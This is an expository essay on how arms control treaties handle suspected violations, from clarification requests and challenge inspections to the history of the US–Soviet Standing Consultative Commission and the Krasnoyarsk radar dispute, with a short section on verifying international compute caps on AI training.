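# Clarification Procedures and Challenge Inspections for Suspected Treaty Violations

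## Why treaties provide steps between suspicion and punishment

Arms control treaties use clarification procedures and challenge inspections to deal with suspected violations. A clarification procedure obliges a state to answer when another member asks about an activity that looks like a breach. A challenge inspection sends inspectors at short notice to a place where a member suspects a violation. Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements contain the best-known versions. Both procedures are meant to establish what happened before any government decides whether to impose sanctions, build up its own forces or leave the treaty.

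A recent case shows why governments need these steps. On 22 June 2020 a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and China called the accusation groundless. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, found the mix of seismic waves consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he could not rule out a natural event. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban, reported two very small events twelve seconds apart. Its network can currently identify only explosions of roughly 500 tonnes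 of TNT or more. Dando estimated that a bomb producing a signal this size would have a yield of perhaps tens of tonnes, or far more if the testers had muffled it in a large cavity.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government with this kind of evidence can wrongly accuse a state that has complied with the treaty, which statisticians call a false alarm, or wrongly conclude that a cheating state is complying, which they call a miss.

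Missed violations and false alarms damage a treaty in different ways. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2021) describes two purposes of verification, to deter potential violators and to reassure states that comply. Missed violations undermine deterrence. As Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to gain more from cheating than it loses when others find out, and a government that explains away the evidence imposes no loss. False alarms undermine reassurance, because a state that is accused despite complying gets little for its restraint. They also make it harder for the two sides to resolve the matter through talks.

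Many suspicious acts fall somewhere between guilt and innocence. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s study from the Stockholm peace research institute, lists violations caused by negligence, disputes caused by loose treaty wording, and apparent violations that are only misread intelligence. One of its examples is the discovery in 1975 that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins after President Nixon had ordered them destroyed. The study warns against public accusation in such cases, since a government that might have quietly corrected a subordinate will tend to defend him instead.

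How much evidence should a government demand, then, before it accuses? O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, sets the problem out formally. Let *p* be the probability of a violation that an analyst would have given before seeing the evidence, and let *L* be the strength of the evidence: how many times likelier it is to turn up if the other side is cheating than if it is not. The probability after seeing the evidence is then

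*p′ = pL / (pL + 1 − p)*

Suppose two analysts read the same seismogram, which is three times as likely to appear if there was a violation as if there was not. An analyst who started at 10 per cent ends at 25 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent ends at 75. Accusing makes sense when the odds of a violation, *p′ / (1 − p′)*, exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a false alarm is twice as harmful as a miss, the probability of a violation must exceed two thirds. The second analyst therefore accuses and the first does not, although they agree on the harms and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

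Better instruments do not necessarily reduce this doubt. Reagan administration officials in the 1980s wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, and O'Neill built his model partly to answer them. In one example, a poor detector signals a violation in 30 per cent of guilty cases and 20 per cent of innocent ones, while a better detector does so in 76 and 10 per cent. The other side cheats about 53 per cent of the time when the observer has the poor detector and about 12 per cent when the observer has the better one. But when the better detector signals a violation, the observer should put the chance of cheating at only 50 per cent, against 63 per cent with the poor one, because the other side is now much less likely to cheat in the first place. O'Neill uses the example only to prove that this can happen, not to forecast that it will. Still, it is a reason to doubt that good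 enough satellites would make further inquiry unnecessary.

The obvious remedy is to gather more evidence before anyone makes an accusation. O'Neill gives the example of a seismic network combined with a right to drill for radioactivity wherever the network detects a suspicious event. This cuts false alarms almost to zero, though some real explosions still go undetected. However, a government with such a check tends to become more cautious about accusing, and the other side knows it. In one of O'Neill's examples of this kind of test, cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both sides still prefer the new arrangement.

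### What a state can see, and where it may look

Suspicion usually starts with national technical means, a state's own ways of monitoring others from a distance, such as satellites and signals interception. The US–Soviet treaties of the 1970s rely on these means and forbid interference with them, but do not define them. SIPRI attributes this to secrecy on both sides. American negotiators did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems, and an incomplete list might have left the unlisted ones without protection. By the usual American account, the Soviet Union would not recognise listening posts in third countries.

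Satellite photographs do not show what goes on inside a building, so many later treaties add on-site inspections. A declared site is a place that a state has reported to its treaty partners because it holds or makes something the treaty controls. A routine inspection is a scheduled or expected visit to a declared site and implies no suspicion. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, made because a state suspects a violation.

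A careful cheat will avoid the places that inspectors already visit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, allowed inspections of listed missile facilities until 2001. When the United States later suspected that a new Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, the treaty no longer allowed any inspections. Podvig and Woolf (2019) add in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the INF procedures suited the missiles that existed in 1987 and could not have established the range of a new one.

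### The steps in order

The full sequence, combined from several treaties, starts with a private question, goes through a standing commission, a formal request for clarification, an inspection on request and a factual report, and ends with a decision by a political body. Few treaties contain every step, and no state has to use them all.

When one foreign ministry privately questions another, it gives up some secrecy, since any precise question reveals what its satellites or intercepts have detected. But asking privately can bring out an innocent explanation or a quiet correction before either side has a public position to defend. The United States has also tried this over Lop Nur. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes American officials pressing China for a response on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. They have few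 other options, because the test ban treaty's on-site inspections become available only when the treaty enters into force, and neither country has ratified it.

A government that raises a concern but withholds its evidence keeps that evidence secret, but may not get a useful answer. In the INF dispute, the United States first raised its concern in 2013. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and did not publicly describe the alleged violation until November 2018. Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Russia knew which missile was meant, but they conclude that the piecemeal disclosure left the two governments without an agreed account of the facts. The treaty ended in August 2019.

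A standing commission, such as the US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission of 1972, is a permanent private forum where officers, diplomats and technical specialists from both sides meet regularly. Raising a concern there takes time and exposes the asking state's sources to some extent, but it puts little prestige at risk because most of the agenda is routine technical business. The discussion can show whether the two sides disagree about what happened or only about what the treaty means.

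A formal clarification request puts a suspicion on record. For example, under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state must answer a request within ten days, and if the request goes through the treaty's Executive Council, every other member of the treaty learns of it. The requesting state therefore risks its reputation if it had no good reason to ask. It gets either an official account that it can compare with its own intelligence or an evasive reply, which is also informative.

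Requesting an inspection is more burdensome. The requesting state has to set out the information behind its suspicion, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention it may have to bear part of the expense if the Council finds that it abused the right. It also has to consider that its rivals have the same right. An inspection can produce physical evidence that no written answer would contain, but it can also reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments have bargained hard over inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban while the United States asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty concluded that year did not cover underground tests.

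A factual report follows the visit and can reveal what the team found and how far the host let it look. The requesting state then loses control of the public account, because a report that the team found nothing will circulate as widely as a report that it found a weapon. The final step is a decision by a political body. Seeking one takes diplomatic effort and risks a public defeat, but the result shows the requesting state which other governments accept its case. The bilateral US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties have no such body, so each party decides for itself and can, in the extreme, withdraw.

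A serious objection to proceeding in steps is that it gives a guilty state time and privacy. Reagan administration officials used the commission much less than their predecessors and made their charges public, on the ground that the violations were serious and looked premeditated. The argument is that if fear of exposure deters cheating, someone has to expose the cheaters. The strength of this objection depends on what the suspected state can do in the meantime. A large radar will still be there after diplomats have talked, but a laboratory can remove evidence in days. This is a reason to set short deadlines and to let a state skip the early steps when it must. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to skip them, urging members to consult first "whenever possible" but preserving their right to demand an inspection at once.

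### Why inspectors report and governments judge

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention report factual findings and assess the access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council, made up of member governments, decides whether a violation has occurred. Inspections under the US–Russian treaties likewise supply data, and each state draws its own conclusion.

O'Neill's formula helps to explain the division. An inspection team can say how strong the evidence is, but it has no special knowledge of how likely the other side was to cheat, and no authority to decide how much a false accusation or a missed violation would harm a particular country. States can also disagree about what a treaty prohibits. In the 1980s both sides knew where the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood, but argued over whether its purpose and position made it illegal. Inspectors also depend on the cooperation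 of the states they visit. SIPRI cites this as a reason why the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has not publicly named governments over minor anomalies.

Undisputed facts therefore do not always lead to a finding that a party broke the treaty. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a multiple-warhead version of its Topol-M and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical, and Podvig and Woolf write that by all indications both parties knew it. The United States apparently chose not to object, and the treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the RS-24's container would distinguish the two missiles.

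Critics can fairly say that this lets politics shape the verdict. According to SIPRI, mid-level American intelligence officials in the 1970s tended to screen out ambiguous signs of Soviet cheating, while under Reagan the same intelligence system interpreted them in the worst light. A written factual report does not remove that bias, but it gives other governments something to check the verdict against.

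### Limits on AI training

An international limit on artificial intelligence would raise the same problem of telling guilt from innocence. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the compute used to train a model, or on the size of a computing cluster. Large training runs take place in data centres, which house thousands of specialised chips with their power supply and cooling. A prohibited run can look like ordinary computing because it uses the same equipment. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so heavy power use shows that the chips are busy but not what they are being used for. To learn more, a monitor might ask for chip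 inventories, utilisation records, network traffic and details of the training work, which would also reveal how a laboratory builds its models and how fast a state can mobilise its computing power.

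## How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. According to a Ford administration paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the United States proposed a forum for discussing compliance in the second week of the talks. The Soviet side accepted the idea before the end of the year. The proposal led to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which dealt chiefly with two agreements signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

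### The mandate

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty is the commission's charter, and the Interim Agreement adopted it by reference. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints the text, which gives the two governments seven tasks:

- (a) to consider questions about compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- (b) to provide "on a voluntary basis" the information that either side considers necessary for confidence in compliance;
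- (c) to consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- (d) to consider changes in the strategic situation that bear on the treaty;
- (e) to agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling missile defences that the treaty does not allow;
- (f) to consider ways of making the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- (g) to consider further limits on strategic arms.

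The phrase about ambiguous situations allowed a government to ask about an activity without first deciding that it was a violation. In 1973 and 1974, for example, American analysts saw signs that the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, was tracking ballistic missiles in test flights. The Soviet Union might have been turning the system into a missile defence, which the treaty forbade, or it might have been using the radar to measure its own tests. The United States could raise the matter without deciding which.

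Item (b) lets either side say what information it needs but requires neither to provide it. This fits agreements that relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, because a duty to answer every question would have exposed sites and records they otherwise left closed. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet officials regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. He said the Americans had learned this at a 1958 conference on surprise attack.

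Some questions were still easy to answer. When the Soviet Union asked in 1978 about new American early-warning radars, the Americans replied with technical data, much of it already public. When the Soviet Union asked whether the Americans had properly dismantled an unfinished missile-defence site in Montana, they showed before-and-after photographs.

The treaty left the commission's organisation to later documents. A memorandum of 21 December 1972 formally established the commission and extended its work to a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The memorandum provided for a commissioner and a deputy on each side and at least two sessions a year, plus an extra session whenever either commissioner asked for one with reasonable notice.

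The commissioners signed the regulations on 30 May 1973. They were to take turns presiding and to tell each other beforehand, "when possible", what they meant to discuss, but either could raise any relevant matter at a meeting. They could also exchange messages between sessions, bring in experts and set up working groups. Paragraph 8 made the proceedings private unless both commissioners consented to publication.

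### Sessions in Geneva

The President appointed the American commissioner and deputy. Graybeal had worked on foreign missiles at the CIA for fourteen years before he joined the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and his deputies were brigadier generals. The Soviet Union instead chose a general, G. I. Ustinov, as its first commissioner and a diplomat, Victor Karpov, as his deputy. Each side also had an executive secretary, a deputy executive secretary and as many advisers as its government chose to send. The American advisers came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the arms control agency and the intelligence services. A senior intelligence officer in the delegation advised on how to ask about an activity without revealing how the United States had learned of it.

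Soviet delegates had little room to improvise. According to Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, they arrived with written directives and prepared statements, reported the American arguments to an interagency group in Moscow and delivered the replies they received. Everard concludes that the Soviet side used the commission more for communication than for negotiation. American delegates also worked under instructions, which the President approved.

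The Commission's workload was heavier than "twice a year" suggests. A chronology in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) lists eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976. Seven lasted roughly five to eleven weeks each. A special session, which the United States requested in early 1975 to discuss compliance, lasted a little over two weeks.

Meetings generally alternated between the Soviet mission in Geneva and an annex of the American one. The commissioners met in plenary sessions and also in a smaller group with their deputies and executive secretaries. Graybeal recalled that Ustinov preferred the smaller group for sensitive questions, although the two men still exchanged formal statements there. Working groups drafted texts, often word by word. According to the commission's minutes from June 1974, Ustinov read out and handed over a Soviet wording for one paragraph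 on dismantling weapons. Graybeal accepted it in principle and asked to insert the words "or destruction". Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, testified that compliance questions took up only a small fraction of the commission's time.

The commission had no inspectors, so neither side could use it to visit a suspect site. Each side had one delegation, and every decision needed the consent of both. When the commissioners disagreed about the facts or the meaning of a treaty, nobody could overrule them. According to *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the commission also could not impose sanctions and could succeed only when leaders in both capitals wanted a mutually satisfactory solution.

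This equality also affected the agenda. Buchheim said that the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of compliance topics and would find an American activity to question if its own activities were attracting too much attention. By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six. Graybeal thought that only one of the Soviet questions, about shelters over American missile silos, reflected a real concern. If he was right, the totals are a poor measure of how well either side was complying.

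### From intelligence finding to closed question

American questions about Soviet compliance began with the intelligence agencies, which compared Soviet activity with the terms of the agreements. If something looked doubtful, an interagency working group of the National Security Council studied it and made a recommendation. The President then decided whether to raise it. The State Department described this process in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing.

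In an early case, American intelligence found in 1973 that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at its missile fields, although the Interim Agreement banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative research institute, there were about 150 of them, and they reportedly had the blow-away doors and suspension equipment of missile silos. Everard dates the first American inquiry to June 1973. But Graybeal testified that the commission did not take up compliance issues until the special session of 1975, so the inquiry probably went through another channel.

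The Soviet Union answered that the silos were hardened launch control posts. Discussion in Geneva continued through 1975 and 1976 while American agencies gathered more intelligence, which came to support that explanation. In early 1977 the United States closed the question but kept watching for reasons to reopen it. The Soviet reply had given American analysts a specific claim to check, and a commission without inspectors could do little more than that.

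Some suspicions never reached the Commission in Geneva. In 1975 American officials examined events that suggested the Soviet Union might be blinding American satellites, perhaps with lasers. They traced the events to large fires at broken gas pipelines. If they had protested at once, they would have made an accusation that a few weeks of analysis could refute.

No written criteria governed which questions to raise. Buchheim told the senators that a question should not endanger intelligence sources, annoy everyone over something trivial or take more monitoring effort than the subject was worth. It also had to relate to an existing agreement. Beyond that, he said, officials judged each case individually, and he thought they probably should.

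By the 1980s this stage had become a dispute between departments. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the paper that officials sent to the White House eleven days before the commission's twenty-ninth session. It lists sixteen topics that the United States might raise. The President had to decide whether to raise seven of them and how to raise two more. The agencies agreed on whether and how to raise the other seven.

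They also disagreed about how to answer a Soviet proposal for a second approved method of dismantling submarine missile launchers. The State Department wanted to accept the method in return for rules on bombers that might force the Soviet Union to scrap up to 30 aircraft or an equal number of other weapons. The Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs wanted to refuse because the method would make it easier to convert old missile submarines to other military uses. The arms control agency wanted to wait. In a covering memo, the head of the CIA's arms control staff wrote that the executive branch was "highly fractured" over its plans for the session and had been for several years.

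### Agreed procedures

A question could also lead to a written rule that made later questions easier to answer. The commission's first priority was to settle what counted as dismantling a weapon. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union to have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it retired an older launcher for each additional one. The ABM Treaty required each side to remove missile defences beyond the permitted number. Both agreements left the method to the commission, which spent much of its first three sessions on it. Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the resulting protocols, one on offensive weapons and one on missile defences, in Moscow on 3 July 1974.

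For offensive launchers, the procedures were meant to ensure that restoring an old launcher would take longer than building a new one. They listed the required actions and set a deadline. When a new submarine left port for sea trials, the Soviet Union had to begin dismantling the launchers the submarine replaced and finish within four months. Each side reported its progress on the first day of every session.

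American analysts estimated beforehand what the Soviet report would contain. In 1975 they expected it to show six submarine launchers above the 740 mark, but the Soviet side reported 23. The analysts checked again and found the Soviet figure correct. The reports therefore exposed gaps in American monitoring as well as testing Soviet honesty.

These rules let the two sides discuss dates and visible objects rather than intentions. In early 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged, before the Americans raised the matter, that it had missed the deadline for 41 launchers. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on trials until then. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of. It violated the procedures, but he did not believe the Soviet Union had ever had too many working launchers.

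Detailed rules also produce breaches that hardly matter. The United States once complained that a Soviet notice about dismantled test launchers was inaccurate, even though it accepted that putting the launchers back into service would have had no strategic significance. Graybeal thought monitoring every detail at almost completely dismantled launch sites wasted intelligence resources.

He also saw a danger in defining terms too closely. The ABM Treaty forbade both sides to test other systems, such as anti-aircraft radars, "in an ABM mode", and he believed that defining this phrase with numerical limits would invite the other side to design around them. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* later defined it without numerical limits. A radar counts as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it tracks a strategic missile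 and guides an interceptor towards it, but not if it is built and used only to take measurements during weapons tests.

That exemption could have revived the dispute over the SA-5, whose radar might have been used for an exempt purpose. The two sides therefore also agreed not to use air-defence radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles in flight, because this activity, though harmless in itself, looked too much like a forbidden one. An air-defence radar seen doing this would now be breaking the rule whatever its purpose. Any remaining doubts about individual radars would go back to the commission.

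### The argument over secrecy

Buchheim defended the privacy rule in his 1979 testimony, saying it had made exchanges in the commission "rather candid and direct". Delegates even used the word "cheating" there, though he thought most governments responded badly to such charges in public. Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders declared it a violation. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked whether one commissioner could block publication. Graybeal replied that the negotiators had made clear that the rule gave no commissioner a veto over his government, though nobody had yet tested this.

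Soviet officials had already complained about leaks. Articles in the American press speculated about Soviet violations before the special session of 1975, and Kissinger noted more speculation after it in *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1975). Soviet officials protested again in March 1978, a month after the United States published an official summary of the compliance questions. American officials answered that they had to keep the public informed, and the Soviet Union did not formally raise the matter again before the hearing.

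Critics thought the commission shielded violations. Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that the silo question took seven years to resolve from the start of construction and that the United States ended up accepting the Soviet position. Everard replies that intelligence takes time to assess, that the commission held only eight routine meetings while the question was open, and that launch-control silos were legal. The reply is convincing on the outcome but less so on the delay, because by Everard's own account American analysts had seen some of the silos by 1972 and mistaken them for missile silos.

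Senator Edmund Muskie made a more damaging point at the hearing, that the public will believe a specific charge without a specific answer before it believes a general assurance. Four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit of 740 submarine launchers in August 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that by then the Soviet Union had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers to compensate. He said this in a closed session, so the public could not read his answer until the committee released the transcript on 7 November, with some passages still deleted.

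Congress knew more than the public about the commission's work. Six committees, those responsible for foreign affairs, the armed services and intelligence in each house, received a record of every understanding reached in the commission. The State Department sent the 1974 procedures to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee within two months of their signature, though they remained secret at Soviet request. In July 1979 the committee also received a top-secret history of every question either side had raised.

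The committees did not receive the minutes of the working group that prepared the President's decisions. They could learn what the United States had asked and how each question had ended, but they had no regular way to find out what officials had chosen not to ask. Senator John Glenn feared that an administration that had spent months promoting a treaty would be slow to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that anyone who wanted a treaty to last would raise doubts early, before those doubts could undermine it. Both motives are plausible, and Congress could not tell from the papers it received which had prevailed.

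## What the Commission settled, and the disputes it could not

The State Department's July 1979 report, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, was the fullest public account of the commission's early cases at the time. Carter administration officials wrote it while asking the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons signed that June, so they had reason to present the commission as a success. The report only summarizes the Soviet answers, but it describes most cases in enough detail to follow them from the first sighting to the outcome. In several, one side changed its conduct while insisting that what it had been doing was allowed.

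### Questions that ended with an explanation or a change

In 1973 and 1974, a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles. When the United States raised the matter, Soviet officials replied that they had tested no air-defence radar in an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) mode and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. The Americans saw the activity stop soon afterwards. The State Department judged that turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system. The United States therefore lost little by never learning what the radar had been doing.

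American officials also asked about concealment. Both 1972 agreements forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but neither side had to change its existing construction or maintenance practices. During 1974 the Soviet Union began hiding much more of its work on strategic weapons. The Americans could still verify the agreements, but said they might not be able to if the concealment kept growing. By early 1975 they no longer saw it growing. In early 1977 they saw a large net over a missile silo that Soviet crews were converting at a test range. The Interim Agreement barred any significant increase in the size of silos, so the United States needed to measure the silo under the net. Soviet officials maintained that the agreement did not apply to this work, but later took the net down.

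The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Crews working on Minuteman silos had long put up weather shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 they began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment. The United States answered that the shelters only kept out the weather, but in early 1977 it cut their size by almost half. Soviet officials said the smaller shelters still blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans replied that they had done enough.

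The dispute resumed in November 1978 in the SALT II negotiations, where the Soviet side worried more specifically that the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from launchers for those with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides agreed in SALT II not to cover their silos in ways that impeded verification.

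Other questions needed only information to settle. In early 1975 the Soviet Union asked about 177 American launchers for two obsolete missiles, Atlas and Titan I. The United States had taken them out of service by the end of 1966 and argued that the 1972 agreement did not cover them. It nevertheless described their condition to show that nobody could reactivate them quickly, and the discussion ended by mid-1975.

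Some disputes arose because the agreements did not define their terms. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones but did not specify how big a heavy missile was. On the last day of the negotiations, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation had already rejected. When the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, a much larger light missile, the United States raised the matter in early 1975, although it accepted that the missile did not violate the agreement. The commission put the question aside because it was already being addressed by the SALT II negotiators, who settled it by limiting a missile's launch weight and the weight it could deliver.

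In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where its test missiles came down. The Americans identified it as a missile-defence radar, which the ABM Treaty allowed only in the permitted defence areas and at existing or agreed test ranges. In 1972 the United States had given the Soviet delegation a list of such ranges that left out Kamchatka, and the Soviet side had neither confirmed nor corrected it. But an older missile-defence radar was already there when the treaty was signed. The commission agreed that Kamchatka counted as a test range, and the Soviet Union kept the new radar. The commission also established that the Soviet Union had only one other test range, at Sary Shagan, and that any new one would need agreement.

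In October 1978 Soviet officials suggested that new American warning radars in Massachusetts and California, together with others, could become the basis for a nationwide missile defence. The Americans gave a technical answer, and the Soviet officials took note of it. Five years later the two governments argued over the same part of the treaty, this time with the Americans raising the concern about the Soviet side.

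### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty prohibited building a missile defence of the whole country or laying the base for one. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, took longer to build than any other component, so the treaty required any new warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. There it could detect an attack but could not follow warheads across the interior and guide interceptors towards them. The rule exempted radars used to track objects in space or verify treaties.

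In July 1983 the United States detected a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States asked for a special session of the commission. The founding memorandum provided for one at either commissioner's request, but the Soviet side refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*.

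The two commissioners discussed the radar in Geneva later that year. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange, drawing on a secret American report that administration officials had leaked to the *Washington Times*. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, said the radar violated the treaty and asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had resolved the matter. Viktor Starodubov called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track objects in space, including crewed Soviet spacecraft during flight and landing, and would help check that both sides met their obligations in space.

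The Americans could test this explanation because it was specific. Ellis replied that the radar could not observe spacecraft entering orbit or landing after launches from Soviet test ranges. It resembled radars that the Soviet Union itself had identified as warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), a later set of American instructions, added that the antenna pointed in the best direction for watching the horizon, where missiles first appear. The radar would see satellites in medium and high orbits only occasionally, and the Soviet Union had other radars that tracked them better.

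In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, to explain why the Soviet Union built the radar there. A permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After long debate among officials, Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, and the General Staff chose the site largely because of cost. Space tracking could serve as the public explanation and was not entirely false. If this account is right, the Soviet Union knowingly broke the rule to save money and was not preparing the nationwide defence that Washington feared.

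Podvig and Woolf also doubt that the violation mattered militarily, since the radar was part of the warning network and unsuited to directing interceptors. They think it mattered politically because it raised legitimate doubts about Soviet compliance elsewhere. The Reagan administration made its accusation public in 1984, soon after announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that the ABM Treaty did not allow. The accusation helped the administration answer domestic critics of the programme. Soviet officials replied with charges against new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in these charges, but the Soviet Union never managed to get the American complaint dropped in exchange for dropping its own.

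At least one official in Moscow had privately accepted the American case by the end of 1986. In a note dated 24 December, published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country. He added that the Americans had received many explanations about space and disputed them. His note supports the leaked American account of the Soviet position, which would otherwise depend on American sources alone.

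Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987. The visitors confirmed that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They largely agreed that it would be a poor radar for missile defence and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites either. Podvig and Woolf, relying on an interview with a former Soviet delegate, report that the Soviet side also had to concede in the commission that the radar would be of little use for tracking satellites. Construction stopped in October 1987.

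After that the argument was mostly about what the Soviet Union would do with the building and what it would get in return. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in the summer of 1988 Viktor Karpov, once the first Soviet deputy commissioner and by then the foreign ministry's chief arms control official, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Karpov still denied any violation. But according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the five-yearly treaty review that August, he told the American delegate, William Burns, over lunch that his government knew the radar was in the wrong place.

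Karpov suggested restricting the radar's beam with electronic or physical baffles and letting American inspectors confirm the result. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said Moscow might have to destroy the radar, but would expect a joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty. Six days later he said he had no authority to offer to destroy the radar and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested running the radar jointly to track objects in deep space. The United States rejected this, and the review ended without a joint statement.

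American officials wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations. They argued that the rule on location gave each side time to respond before the other could complete a nationwide defence, and that a finished or nearly finished radar removed this protection whoever operated it. For the same reason, they did not think removing the equipment would be enough. Karpov later proposed agreeing that the radar "would be dismantled" and leaving the method to technical talks. Burns asked what "dismantled" meant and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, argued that the only sure method was to destroy the buildings that housed the antennas. The commission had written such definitions in the 1970s, but by 1988 senior officials were arguing over this one.

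Years of public accusation had also made it harder for Moscow to back down. Karpov asked the United States not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union changed its position. In October 1988 Moscow handed the station to its Academy of Sciences. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador said the affair had become a matter of "face", with the Americans as determined to get an admission as the Russians were to withhold it.

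In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Bush agreeing to dismantle the radar, which had never gone into operation. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker, at a meeting in Wyoming, that the Soviet Union would dismantle it completely. Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation on 23 October, telling the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) also quotes him as saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and he implied that the military had misled it. Katayev's note makes this hard to accept for the years after 1986, when a member of the party's central staff had set out the essential facts.

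### Commission or politics

Podvig and Woolf give the commission some credit for this result. The two sides opened the discussion there and came to agree on what the complaint was about, though not on whether it was a violation. The exchange in 1983 also committed the Soviet Union to an explanation that American analysts, members of Congress and eventually Soviet officials could compare with the building. But the commission could not make the Soviet Union demolish anything. Nearly three years passed between Katayev's note and Gorbachev's letter, and no new fact about the radar explains the change.

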